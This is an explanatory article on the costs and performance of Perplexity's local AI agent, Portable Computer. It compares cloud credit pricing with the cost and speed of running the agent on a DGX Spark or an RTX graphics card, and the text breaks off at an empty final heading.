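# Perplexity's Portable Computer: what credit-free local work costs, and when it beats the cloud

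## What Portable Computer is and what its users do not pay for

Portable Computer is an AI agent that runs on its user's own hardware. It is the local version of Perplexity Computer, an agent that works in the cloud and charges in credits (100 credits cost $1). Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, released the local version on 25 August 2026 with the chipmaker Nvidia, whose graphics processors the software needs. Work that stays on the user's machine uses no credits, which accounts for much of the interest in the product. Users instead pay for the machine and a subscription, and they get a smaller model than the ones in the cloud. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much work they have, what kind it is, and a billing rule that some of the launch coverage got wrong.

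### Agents, tokens and open weights

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which answers questions, an agent takes a task, such as finding the avoidable fees in a folder of brokerage statements, and works through it in steps. The language model chooses an action, other software carries it out (it opens a file, runs a command or searches the web), and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. The software around the model is called the harness, and it consists of the standing instructions, the tools, and the control code that passes results back and forth. A local agent also needs an inference server, a program cloud customers never see, which loads the model onto the graphics processor and runs it. The technology site HotHardware's launch report lists the model, server and harness as the parts of any local set-up, and Portable Computer installs all three together.

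Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of about three-quarters of an English word, and cloud providers generally bill by the token or in a unit that rises with the work done. A question and answer in a chat may take a few hundred tokens. Agents use many more because the model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness has to resend the instructions and the task history each time. As a hypothetical example, if the instructions and tool descriptions take up 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000 more, the model reads 43,000 tokens at the twentieth step, about the length of a short book, and 480,000 over all twenty steps. The total for n steps is 5,000n + 1,000n(n − 1), so forty steps take 1.76 million tokens, more than three and a half times as many for twice the steps. Caching, which stores the work already done on repeated text, reduces the cost of rereading but does not eliminate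 it.

Perplexity's own tests suggest totals of this size. TechSpot's *Perplexity and Nvidia launch "Portable Computer"* reports that the local agent used 520,000 tokens on a Perplexity benchmark of 53 tasks, but doesn't make clear whether that is the average per task or the sum for all 53. It is very probably the average, because a sum of 520,000 would leave under 10,000 tokens per task, too few to read the sources for a research report. A price per token that hardly matters in a chat therefore adds up quickly in agent work.

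Running an agent at home also requires a model that users can download. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep their strongest models, called frontier models, on servers and sell access to them. An open-weight model has parameters, the numbers set during training, that anyone can download and run. Portable Computer uses Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model has 27 billion parameters and came out earlier in the same month as Portable Computer.

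### Releases since February 2026

Perplexity launched the cloud agent in late February 2026, at first only for subscribers to Max, its most expensive consumer plan. The agent divided tasks among 19 models from several companies, with Claude Opus 4.6 handling orchestration and coding (Goldman, 2026, *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*). The chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, emphasized that it ran in the cloud. OpenClaw, by contrast, is an open-source agent that people typically run on their own machines with broad access to files and passwords. Srinivas compared it to malware because such a program can so easily damage or expose data. Six months later, Perplexity put its own agent on the user's machine but restricted what it can access, which addresses at least part of his objection.

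On 25 August, Perplexity and Nvidia presented the DGX Spark as the machine for Portable Computer. It is a small desktop computer with Nvidia's GB10 chip and 128 GB of memory shared by the processor and the graphics unit. Reports differ on whether ordinary Linux PCs with Nvidia's RTX graphics cards could also run the program that day. Nuñez (2026), in *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer*, wrote that they could, and HotHardware named the cards. TechSpot agrees but links to Nuñez's report, so it adds little evidence. Nvidia's notice that morning mentioned only the DGX Spark and described support for RTX cards as "coming soon". Linux PCs probably worked from the start, since the reports that say so give the operating system, the minimum memory and the models of card. But Nvidia was the launch partner and ought to have known, so the question remains open. It affects nine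 days at most, because Nvidia's *Sparks Fly* (2026) listed the program as available on RTX cards under Linux on 3 September.

A Windows version followed in mid-September. Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity’s local AI agent comes to Windows* reported on 15 September that the release added tasks that repeat on a schedule and local MCP servers for desktop apps. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for linking models to tools.) Geekzone's *Perplexity portable computer is now available on Windows* (2026) lists connectors (links to outside services) for Microsoft Outlook, OneDrive and Word, as well as Google Drive, Gmail, Slack and GitHub. According to both reports, support for the DGX Station, Nvidia's much larger deskside workstation, was expected soon.

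A week later, Popular AI (2026), in *Perplexity Portable Computer needs 24GB VRAM*, described the same terms and said that another promised item, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model, had not yet arrived. News coverage from October and November does not appear to mention the arrival of either item or any new terms, though Perplexity could have added a model in a routine update that no one reported.

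### What runs on the machine

Perplexity said in its launch announcement that the whole system runs on the user's hardware: the orchestrator, which is the model that plans a task and assigns its parts; the subagents, which carry out those parts; and the harness. tbreak also lists a planner, a router that directs requests to the right tool, and a local search index. According to Popular AI, only one local model runs at a time on Windows, so the same model presumably does both the planning and the work. The agent can read PDFs and text files, run shell commands under human supervision, take dictation and search the web.

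Perplexity built the harness around the weaknesses of a small model. Qwen 3.8 27B has an advertised context window of about 260,000 tokens, which is the amount of text it can take into account at once, but Perplexity found that it begins to struggle beyond 100,000, Nuñez reported. Its engineers therefore kept the standing instructions short and the core tools few. Other abilities come from "skills", bundles of instructions that the harness loads when a task needs them and drops afterwards. The engineers also rewrote popular connectors as compact command-line tools, because the usual MCP versions fill the context with descriptions. When a task still grows too long, the harness summarises earlier material to get back under 100,000 tokens, a step that SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* (2026) describes as context compaction. In the worked example above,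 each measure reduces either the 5,000 tokens at the start or the 2,000 that each step adds, which saves time rather than credits on a local machine.

The agent's code runs inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps it out of parts of the operating system it doesn't need. The sandbox also blocks unauthorised network connections. If the sandbox is unavailable, the harness switches itself off, whereas many open-source harnesses run commands with all the user's permissions. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC* still calls for more detail about what the agent can reach and who controls the permissions, which is reasonable because the program reads sensitive documents such as tax returns.

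At launch, users could choose between Qwen 3.8 27B as Alibaba released it and PPLX 27B, a version that Perplexity trained further on its own harness. On Windows, Popular AI found only PPLX 27B on offer. Geekzone describes the Windows model as a Qwen 3.8 27B "post-trained to work with Perplexity Computer", which also fits PPLX 27B, so the two are probably the same model. Only Quijano, in *Nvidia and Perplexity partner to bring AI to local hardware*, also lists Qwen 3.6 35B, an older and larger model. According to Tom's Guide, users will also be able to bring their own model and inference server.

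Qwen 3.8 27B is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. This makes it slow for its size. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, but it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it should run several times faster on the same machine, perhaps with some loss of quality.

Either way, the graphics processor needs at least 24 GB of memory. Quijano, an analyst who attended the pre-launch briefing, reported that the companies sized the models to fit that figure because so much of Nvidia's range has at least that much memory. At 16 bits each, 27 billion parameters would fill 54 GB. Compressing them to 4 bits each, a common form of quantisation, reduces that to about 13.5 GB. The remaining memory has to hold the working data for the context window and everything else on the card. HotHardware therefore expected a 24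 GB card to have little room for long contexts. It expected the overflow to go to slower main memory or, on some inference servers, to stop the model from running. The DGX Spark has 128 GB, and 80% of it was in use in the demonstration that Quijano watched.

Among Nvidia's consumer cards, the RTX 3090 and 4090 qualify with exactly 24 GB of memory, as does the RTX 5090 with 32 GB. The newer RTX 5080 is fast but has only 16 GB, which is too little. Quijano calls the 5090 the only consumer card that qualifies, but he considered only the current generation. Someone who already owns a 3090 needs no new hardware.

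### What uses credits and what does not

At the press briefing on 24 August, Nate Kupp, Perplexity's vice president of engineering for infrastructure, demonstrated Portable Computer on a DGX Spark. The agent reviewed each document in an imaginary private investor's folder, which held investment documents and 1099s, the US tax forms that report income such as dividends. It flagged fees that the investor did not need to pay. In the cloud version, an on-screen counter adds up the credits as the agent works. Nuñez reported that Kupp pointed out that the counter in the demonstration was "just parked at zero". The task suited the billing rule perfectly, since all the documents were on the disk and none of the work needed a larger model.

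Whether a task uses credits depends on where each of its steps runs. Every task starts on the user's machine, and steps that the local model completes use no credits. If the local model cannot manage a step, the program can send it to a frontier model in the cloud with the user's permission. Only the cloud portion of a task uses credits, as HotHardware states most clearly. A task can therefore be mostly free but still use some credits. A user who refuses every request to use the cloud spends no credits but may be left with an unfinished task.

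Quijano states that users need a paid Perplexity subscription to download and run the program, whether the work happens locally or in the cloud. The cheapest qualifying plan, Pro, costs $20 a month, or $240 a year if paid monthly. The headline of Ubergizmo's *Perplexity Portable Computer Brings Offline AI With Zero Monthly Fees* (2026) was therefore wrong about the fees. The "zero token costs" in Nuñez's headline is accurate only for local steps.

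Portable Computer and Perplexity's cloud agent both require a paid plan, so the subscription fee doesn't affect the choice between them for someone on the same plan. The fee does matter to someone comparing Portable Computer with a free open-source harness such as OpenClaw, which can run an open-weight model on the same graphics card. That person would be paying Perplexity for the packaging, the connectors and the further-trained model.

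Running out of credits should not stop local work. Perplexity explains on its help page about credits that when they run out, active tasks pause and users cannot start new tasks "that use credits", and a purely local task uses none. This is only an inference from the wording, because a week after the launch Perplexity had not mentioned Portable Computer on that page.

An agent on a local machine can still search the web and reach outside services through connectors, but no published account states whether these steps use credits. HotHardware and Tom's Guide list web search with reading PDFs and running shell commands, as if it were another local tool, in which case searches would be free. Android Authority instead groups it with advanced reasoning by frontier models, and Techzine's *Perplexity opts for local AI with Nvidia* gives the need for up-to-date information as a reason for using cloud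 services, so searches might count as cloud steps.

Perplexity's general rules do not settle whether the local agent's searches and connectors use credits. Ordinary searches in Perplexity's search engine use none, which makes free searching plausible. But searches by the cloud agent are part of a Computer task, and Computer tasks do use credits. Perplexity's *What is Computer* also lists "other premium features" as a use of credits, which could include a search service or a connector. Kupp's other demonstration used a connector to post the agent's findings to a Slack channel after it analysed a file of customer data on the machine, but Nuñez does not report what the credit counter showed afterwards.

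A subscriber can check whether local tasks are charged credits for web searches or Slack posts by running one that makes a few searches and one that posts to Slack, while refusing any request to use a cloud model. In the cloud version, each task has a "Usage" menu that shows the credits it has used and the type of usage, and Kupp said that the local app has the same interface. The result would show whether web research, which can take dozens of searches in a single task, is free of credits. It hardly matters for work on files already on the disk.

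## Working out what the same work costs in cloud credits

The review of investment documents that Kupp demonstrated would probably have cost between $3.50 and $9.50 in the cloud, if it counts as the kind of multi-step report or analysis for which Perplexity publishes a typical range. Perplexity's other ranges are about as wide, so the cloud bill that a local machine is supposed to replace is uncertain.

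### Allowances, purchases and caps

On 2 September 2026, Perplexity's help page on credits listed monthly allowances of 10,000 credits for Max, 500 for Enterprise Pro and 15,000 for Enterprise Max, and none for Pro. At 100 credits to the dollar, the Enterprise Pro allowance is worth $5 a month. New consumer subscribers may also get a bonus of 4,000 credits on Pro or 35,000 on Max, once per account. The bonus expires after 30 days.

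The entry for Pro is now out of date. Paid Pro plans have included some Computer usage every week since 9 November, according to *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027*, a review by the product manager Karo Zieminski (2026) based on nine months of near-daily use. A hypothetical allowance of 500 credits a week would cut a regular user's bill by about $22 a month. The sums below leave out the actual allowance, so Pro subscribers will need to subtract whatever their account page shows. Zieminski also mentions "revised pricing", which probably refers to this allowance, because the review's timeline of changes lists no new price per credit.

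*Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026) reported in mid-September that Comet, Perplexity's web browser, now requires Computer credits before its assistant will control the browser. Pro subscribers were unhappy about the change.

Perplexity deducts bonus credits first, then the monthly allowance, then purchased credits. This order suits the subscriber because bonus credits expire and the allowance does not roll over, while purchased credits last until the user has gone a year without using Computer. Perplexity's help page is inconsistent about what happens to purchased credits after cancellation. According to one passage, they stay in the account for up to a year after the plan ends, but according to another, the user forfeits them immediately. It is safer to use them up before cancelling.

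Tasks that pause for lack of credits keep their work and resume once the account has credits again. But an empty account is not a hard limit on spending, because Perplexity also says that a task already under way can run to its end and leave a negative balance, which the next refresh or purchase has to cover. To avoid pauses, users can turn on auto-refill, which buys more credits when the balance falls to 500 on Pro or 2,500 on Max. They choose the size of each refill and a monthly limit.

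Max accounts also have a cap on total credit purchases, which starts at $200 per billing period and can be raised by the user to as much as $5,000. With the $200 cap, a Max subscriber who pays monthly can get 30,000 credits a month for about $400, including the subscription.

### Prices by type of task

Perplexity sorts tasks into four levels of complexity and gives a typical credit range for each, but warns that actual usage may differ. At one cent per credit, the ranges convert to dollars as follows.

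| Level | Example | Credits | Cost | Tasks per 10,000 credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Summary of an earnings call, with risks | 100–350 | $1.00–3.50 | 28–100 |
| Complex | Report comparing competitors' prices and features | 350–950 | $3.50–9.50 | 10–28 |
| Heavy | Pitch deck with market sizing and financials | 875–2,275 | $8.75–22.75 | 4–11 |
| Mega | Analytics dashboard with collected competitor data | 2,400–9,800 | $24–98 | 1–4 |

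The summary at the top of the same help page gives a different range for light tasks, about 15 to 70 credits (15 to 70 cents), which doesn't overlap with the table's range. One range may be older, or the summary may refer to smaller jobs, but Perplexity doesn't explain the difference. Across both ranges, twenty light tasks a month could cost anywhere from $3 to $70.

All these figures also predate 17 September, when Perplexity began letting users choose Light, Standard, High or Ultra effort for a task. Perplexity then selects the model and the amount of reasoning. According to Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), which reposts the company's announcements, Light is meant for routine jobs such as putting invoices into a spreadsheet, and Ultra is meant for complex decisions. A light task run at Ultra effort could well cost more than the table suggests.

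Perplexity refunds the credits when a task fails because of an error on its own side, such as a crashed tool. It does not refund a task that finished with a disappointing result, one that the user stopped halfway, or one that ran as designed but cost more than expected. A usable result therefore costs more on average than a single attempt. If one attempt in five is unusable and the user starts again each time, a good result takes 1.25 attempts on average, and a complex task costs $4.38 to $11.88 instead of $3.50 to $9.50.

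### What users have measured

In *I Tested Perplexity Computer Hard. Here’s How I’d Save Credits Now*, published two weeks after the launch, Zieminski (2026) described a few test prompts whose cost could be worked out from the on-screen counter. A simple summary took 37 credits, a request for product ideas 44, and a research task with web browsing 61. More generally, simple tasks cost under 40 credits, research-heavy ones 50 to 70, and reusable automations 100 or more.

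These results fit the summary on Perplexity's help page much better than its table. All three prompts used between 15 and 70 credits, while the table starts at 100 for light tasks, which include summaries and research.

A later article, *Why Your Perplexity Credits Vanish (and How to Make 10K Last)* (Zieminski, 2026), gives almost the same numbers for June: about 31 credits for a simple task, 50 to 70 for research and upwards of 100 for an automation. The June list probably repeats the earlier measurements rather than confirming them, since 31 credits was the cost in March of writing a text description of one image. In the meantime, on 4 May, Perplexity had replaced Claude Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 as the default orchestrator. The evidence that small tasks use few credits therefore comes from a handful of runs by one careful user, on models that have since been superseded.

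By 13 March, Zieminski had used the first month's 10,000 credits and the 35,000-credit bonus, together worth $450, on automations, research pipelines, websites and a software tool. Zieminski had also bought more credits because two of the automations used more than expected. At 60 credits each, 45,000 credits would pay for 750 small tasks, or about 47 a day since the launch. That is implausibly many for one person, so most of the credits must have gone on large projects, whose cost can't be estimated from Zieminski's short test prompts.

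Zieminski also relays two worse cases from those weeks. A Reddit user asked the agent to find and fix bugs in 280,000 lines of Python code. The run used 21,000 credits, and an attempt to push the result to GitHub used another 2,000, for a total of $230, more than twice the top of Perplexity's mega range. A tester at the software company Builder.io watched the agent repeatedly try to repair a broken installation, at a cost of $200. Both stories are second-hand and date from before May, when Perplexity added live credit tracking and previews of the agent's plan. A user who is watching now has a better chance of noticing such a run in time.

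### Why the cost is hard to predict

Before an agent starts, nobody knows how many steps it will need. A document in an awkward format or a website that fails to load can add steps, and the cost rises faster than the number of steps.

The history that the model rereads at each step includes everything else in the thread. Zieminski found that an audit of a website's search ranking cost about 40 credits in a new thread, but 200 to 320 credits for the same output at the fiftieth message of a long writing thread. The extra credits went on rereading a conversation that had little to do with the audit, and the user could have avoided them by opening a new thread. Perplexity has since begun to summarise long conversations in the background. By its own figures in Releasebot's notes for 6 November, this reduces credits per turn by 7%, which would offset only a small part of the increase Zieminski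 found.

The wording of a request also affects how many credits it uses. An open-ended request to research a market can use more than 500 credits, according to Zieminski in *Perplexity Hub*, while a request for five bullet points and three sources takes a fraction of that. When a task is vague, the agent has to decide when it is finished. The agent can also divide the work among subagents and move from one kind of job to the next. In Perplexity's example, a single prompt leads to parallel web searches, a comparison table, a slide deck and an email. Each of these uses credits, and video generation uses a lot.

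The cost also depends on the model. In August, Perplexity announced that Grok 4.6 had matched Claude Fable 5's score on a benchmark called WANDR at $7.58 per task instead of $20.30. Those benchmark costs may differ from what a subscriber pays in credits, but they show that one model can cost almost three times as much as another that does equally well on the same tasks. If a subscriber leaves the choice to Perplexity, the price of a familiar task can also change when the company changes its default models. Zieminski counted three default orchestrators in the first 68 days.

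In a November review, Zieminski gave cost predictability 5 out of 10, the lowest score on the scorecard, even with the plan previews and spending caps. Zieminski advises developers who need a firm price per task to skip the product.

### A sample month

Suppose someone gives the agent 20 light tasks, 10 complex ones and 2 heavy ones in a month, which is roughly one light task every working day and a substantial report two or three times a week. The table gives two estimates of what this month would cost in credits. The first uses Perplexity's ranges throughout. The second uses Zieminski's figures of 31 to 70 credits for a light task and 100 to 300 for a complex one, but keeps Perplexity's range for heavy tasks because Zieminski has no figure for them.

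| | Perplexity, low | Perplexity, high | Zieminski, low | Zieminski, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 light tasks | 2,000 | 7,000 | 620 | 1,400 |
| 10 complex tasks | 3,500 | 9,500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 heavy tasks | 1,750 | 4,550 | 1,750 | 4,550 |
| Total credits | 7,250 | 21,050 | 3,370 | 8,950 |
| Cost of credits | $72.50 | $210.50 | $33.70 | $89.50 |

The same 32 tasks might therefore cost anywhere from $34 to $210. The two estimates overlap only between about $73 and $90, and $80 is a reasonable planning figure for a user who writes specific instructions and starts a new thread for each task. Someone who works in long threads, or asks for "everything about" a subject, will probably pay more. The ends of each range are extremes, since they assume that all 32 tasks turn out cheap or all turn out expensive. Variation among light tasks hardly matters, because there are enough of them for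 the differences to average out. But a single mega task would add between $24 and $98, and at the upper end it would more than double an $80 monthly bill.

A subscriber can replace these guesses with real numbers in a few weeks by noting the figure in each task's "Usage" menu. Tasks that use only files on the disk are worth recording separately, because they are the most likely to move to a local machine, and only the credits they used in the cloud count towards a saving. For a new Pro subscriber who gets the 4,000-credit bonus, it would cover half of an $80 month.

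### Pro or Max

Max costs $200 a month or $2,000 a year, according to Perplexity's page about the plan. Its 10,000 monthly credits are worth $100 at list price. A Pro subscriber who buys 10,000 credits pays $20 for the plan and $100 for the credits, or $120 in all.

Max is never the cheaper plan for steady use if you count only the credits. Pro costs $20 plus a cent per credit. Max costs $200, which includes the first 10,000 credits, plus a cent for each credit after that.

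| Credits used in the month | Pro | Max | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $40.00 | $200.00 | $160.00 |
| 7,250 (sample month, low) | $92.50 | $200.00 | $107.50 |
| 10,000 | $120.00 | $200.00 | $80.00 |
| 21,050 (sample month, high) | $230.50 | $310.50 | $80.00 |

Above 10,000 credits the difference stays at $80, because both subscribers pay the same price for each further credit. It falls to about $47 if the Max subscriber pays yearly and the Pro subscriber pays monthly. The first month is an exception if Perplexity grants the full bonuses, which bring Max's total to 45,000 credits and Pro's to 4,000. In that case, a new subscriber who expects to use more than 22,000 credits within 30 days pays less on Max.

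The rest of the Max fee pays for extras including quicker access to new models, priority support and a more capable assistant in Comet. *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users* (Sugue, 2026) describes the latest addition, agents that take on a continuing role such as monitoring bug reports and are available only to individual Max subscribers. Whether these extras are worth $80 a month is a matter of taste and has little to do with the price of agent work.

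Zieminski groups users by monthly consumption and reaches a similar conclusion for the lightest group, who use 1,500 to 2,500 credits and would pay $35 to $45 on Pro. The advice for the middle group is less convincing. Zieminski expects these users, who run one automation a day and do occasional research, to reach or exceed the Max allowance of 10,000 credits. But a daily automation at 100 credits uses about 3,000 a month, which costs $50 on Pro including the subscription. Reaching 10,000 would take about 330 credits a day.

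Business plans follow the same pattern. Perplexity's *Enterprise Pricing and Billing* lists Enterprise Pro at $40 per seat a month and Enterprise Max at $325. If organisations can buy extra credits at the consumer price, an Enterprise Pro seat topped up to 15,000 credits costs $185. Enterprise plans may not include Portable Computer, though, so eligibility is worth checking before buying hardware for it. The September release notes list only Pro and Max subscribers as eligible, while their entry for a mixed local and cloud mode on Macs explicitly includes Enterprise.

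For someone already on Max, moving work to a local machine may save nothing at first. The subscription includes the first 10,000 credits each month, and unused ones expire at the end of the month. In the cheaper version of the sample month, a Max subscriber who moved all 32 tasks would still pay $200 and would let 10,000 credits expire instead of 2,750. To save money, that subscriber would have to switch to Pro, which is enough to run Portable Computer. The switch alone would save $107.50 a month even if all the work stayed in the cloud, so running the tasks locally would account for only the remaining $72.50 in savings.

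## Working out what the local machine costs and how much it can do

Nvidia listed the DGX Spark at $4,699 when Portable Computer came out, and at $6,995 less than six weeks later. At the newer price, the hardware would cost roughly $4 to $6 per million tokens if a Spark generated text day and night for three years with a dense model like Portable Computer's. Hardly anyone will keep it that busy, and at a tenth of that use, the hardware cost per token is ten times as high.

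### The price of a DGX Spark

The Spark went on sale in October 2025 at $3,999, which was $1,000 more than Nvidia had first announced, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15*. In February 2026 Nvidia raised the price to $4,699 without changing the hardware. Its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) attributed the increase to a worldwide memory shortage. Buyers could still get the same GB10 chip for less from another manufacturer. The Asus Ascent GX10 cost $3,266.53 in February, with a 1 TB drive instead of Nvidia's 4 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark gets $700 price hike as memory shortages bite*.

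The second price rise was much larger. On 2 October, *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) reported a new price of $6,995 for the 128 GB machine, 75% above the launch price. (Some reports give $6,950.) Funk says buyers could still find a Spark for close to $3,999 in September, so anyone who waited a month to see how Portable Computer turned out may have paid about $3,000 more.

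Buyers may now have to pay more than $6,995. Three weeks after the rise, Clark (2026), in *Nvidia’s DGX Spark has a match from Dell, minus the markup*, compared the Spark to gold dust and recommended Dell's equivalent, which cost $1,000 less. Dell's price advantage did not last. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) checked five manufacturers' US stores on 28 November, though not Nvidia's own, and found only one 128 GB machine with the GB10 chip in stock, the Dell, at $7,901 with a 2 TB drive. Asus listed its version at $5,999 but had sold out. A December buyer could therefore reasonably plan on $6,995 if Nvidia or a retailer has stock, and $7,901 if they don't.

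The cheapest way to buy the same chip new is in a 64 GB version of the machine, which Nvidia introduced on the day of the second price rise and sells only through partners. *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026) gives a starting price of $4,999 and describes the machine as otherwise identical, so it should run the same model at the same speed.

The 64 GB version is probably large enough for one person to run Portable Computer, even though the demonstration that Quijano watched was using about 102 GB. Inference servers commonly reserve most of the available memory for the context window, whether or not a task needs it. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used inference server, reports that on a Spark with a 120-billion-parameter model, the memory reserved for context usually stayed less than 5% full in single-user tests. A 27-billion-parameter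 model leaves even more room. A buyer should still ask Perplexity whether it supports the 64 GB version.

European prices are higher and less certain. 0dev's *Price of NVIDIA DGX Spark AI Workstation Rises to 6,000–8,000 Euros* summarises a Reddit post that puts the earlier price at 4,000 euros. This is weak evidence, but a rise of 50% to 100% is consistent with the American increase. European shop prices include value-added tax, whereas American list prices exclude sales tax. *DGX Spark vs. Mac Studio* found the same gap between the regions at launch.

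Two other kinds of 128 GB machine compete with the Spark. Those with Nvidia's RTX Spark, a chip for Windows PCs, start at $5,999.99. Dell charges only $311 less for one than for its GB10 machine with the same memory and storage. Quijano and HotHardware expected Portable Computer to come to RTX Spark laptops once it supports Windows. Machines with AMD's Strix Halo chip start at $3,499.99 but can't run Portable Computer, which needs Nvidia graphics.

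### What limits the speed

The graphics processor has to read all the model's active parameters from memory for each token it writes, and this reading takes longer than the calculation. The maximum speed in tokens per second is therefore the memory bandwidth (how many bytes the processor can read per second) divided by the number of bytes it reads per token.

The Spark's memory bandwidth is 273 GB per second, which is low for a machine of its price. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* compares it with the RTX 5070, a mid-range gaming card that has a similar graphics processor and 672 GB per second of bandwidth, but only 12 GB of memory. The table gives the Spark's maximum speed for a dense model the size of Qwen 3.8 27B and for a mixture-of-experts model like Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

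| Model | Precision | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 27 billion | 8 bits | 27 GB | 10 |
| Dense, 27 billion | 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 20 |
| Mixture of experts, 3 billion active | 8 bits | 3 GB | 91 |
| Mixture of experts, 3 billion active | 4 bits | 1.5 GB | 182 |

HotHardware reports actual speeds on the Spark of 12 tokens per second for a dense model and 60 for a mixture-of-experts model, but doesn't give the test conditions. A 1,500-word report (about 2,000 tokens) takes nearly three minutes to write at 12 tokens per second and about half a minute at 60.

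The figure of 12 looks low beside a ceiling of 20, but "4-bit" files are often larger than the name suggests. In *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4 on a single DGX Spark*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, the 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B is a 23.4 GB download. It keeps some layers at higher precision to protect quality. Dividing 273 by 23.4 gives 11.7 tokens per second, almost exactly HotHardware's figure. (The true ceiling is slightly higher, because the processor does not need every part of the file for every token.)

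In a second forum post, *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark using vllm*, an owner reports that the 4-bit version generated text 30% to 34% faster than the 8-bit version on one Spark handling 16 prompts at a time. If the 4-bit file had been exactly half the size, it could have run up to twice as fast.

An independent test gives the figure of 60 some support. The blogger tgmerritt ran a single coding request on a GB10 machine and measured 63.7 tokens per second with a 4-bit version of Qwen 3.6 35B, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time. This is only about a third of the ceiling, because reading so few parameters takes little time and the other work in each step, such as choosing the experts and consulting the stored context, takes up a larger share. Better software can recover some of that time. Nvidia reported that its work on llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, sped up mixture-of-experts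 models on the Spark by an average of 35%. The dense model has much less to gain because it already runs close to the limit set by memory speed.

### Guessing several tokens at once

Speculative decoding can get past this ceiling because checking a token takes less time than writing one. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass, reading its parameters only once. The main model keeps the guesses before the first mistake and supplies the correct token there, so each pass yields at least one token and sometimes several. With a correct checking method, the quality of the text does not suffer. In multi-token prediction, an added part of the main model replaces the draft model.

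The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. On code, tgmerritt allowed four guesses per pass with Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model from Google with about 4 billion active parameters. The first guess was right 91% of the time. If the earlier guesses were right, the second, third and fourth were right 90%, 89% and 85% of the time. The average number of tokens per pass was therefore

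1 + 0.91 + (0.91 × 0.90) + (0.91 × 0.90 × 0.89) + (0.91 × 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.85) ≈ 4.1.

The speed rose by less than that, from about 35 tokens per second to 75.7. Making the guesses takes time, and in a mixture-of-experts model each guessed token may need different experts, so the processor has to read more parameters per pass. The model accepted 76% of the guesses on code, which works out at three tokens per pass, but only about half on ordinary prose. An agent that mostly writes reports should therefore speed up less than one that mostly writes programs.

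Nvidia's headline speed for Qwen 3.8 27B, 131 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, relies on multi-token prediction, with up to three guesses per pass. Nvidia ran the test in llama.cpp with a 4-bit file, on a Windows 11 machine with an Intel Core Ultra 9 285K processor and 64 GB of main memory. *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, the description of another 4-bit version of the model, gives about 81 tokens per second on the same card without guessing and 156 with a matching draft model. The 81 is the better figure to compare with HotHardware's 12 for the Spark, because using the 131 would make the card look eleven times as fast. At 81 tokens per second, the card is 6.7 times as fast as the Spark, close to the ratio of their memory bandwidths (the card's 1,792 GB per second is 6.6 times the Spark's).

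Portable Computer probably uses some form of guessing on the Spark. The model in Quijano's screenshot of the demonstration is named "Qwen 3.8 27B DFlash2 (GB10)", and Nvidia describes DFlash as a method of speculative decoding. On the RTX 5090, the two methods of guessing made the model roughly 1.7 and 1.9 times as fast. If the Spark gained as much, it would write 20 to 23 tokens per second instead of the 12 HotHardware gives. This assumes that HotHardware's figure is for the model without guessing, which the file size suggests but HotHardware does not state.

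No independent measurement of Portable Computer's speed appears to have come out by early December. HotHardware promised more coverage once it could try the product, and Quijano's firm, Jon Peddie Research, planned hands-on coverage. Until someone publishes a timed test of the finished product, 12 tokens per second is a cautious estimate for its dense model on the Spark, and 20 is a hopeful one.

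### Graphics cards as a cheaper way in

Someone who already has a desktop PC can add a graphics card instead of buying a Spark. The three consumer cards with enough memory all have several times the Spark's memory bandwidth. The table estimates the two older cards' speeds on the same dense model, with guessing turned off, by scaling the RTX 5090's 81 tokens per second by bandwidth. The power figures are Nvidia's ratings, and those in the first three rows cover only the card.

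| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | Tokens per second | Power rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 42 (estimate) | 350 W |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 46 (estimate) | 450 W |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 81 | 575 W |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB, shared | 273 GB/s | 12 | 240 W |

Popular AI recommends a used RTX 3090 to anyone buying a card only for Portable Computer, and the bandwidth figures support this. The RTX 4090 costs much more, but its memory is only 8% faster, so it would generate text at nearly the same speed. Its far greater computing power would shorten the time it takes to read long documents. The RTX 5090 is clearly faster at both, but in September it still sold for far more than its launch price of $1,999. Popular AI also notes that its extra 8 GB of memory do not give access to a better Portable Computer model on Windows.

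The extra memory does help with long tasks. A 23.4 GB model file would nearly fill a 24 GB card, so the older cards need a more compressed version. The RTX 5090 can hold the version in *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* along with the model's full context window. Perplexity's harness is designed to stay below 100,000 tokens, so an RTX 3090 may manage most tasks, but with less spare memory than a Spark.

A graphics card also needs a PC with a large enough case and power supply. Someone who would have to buy the whole PC should add its price to the card's before comparing the card with a Spark, which is a complete computer.

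### Reading long prompts

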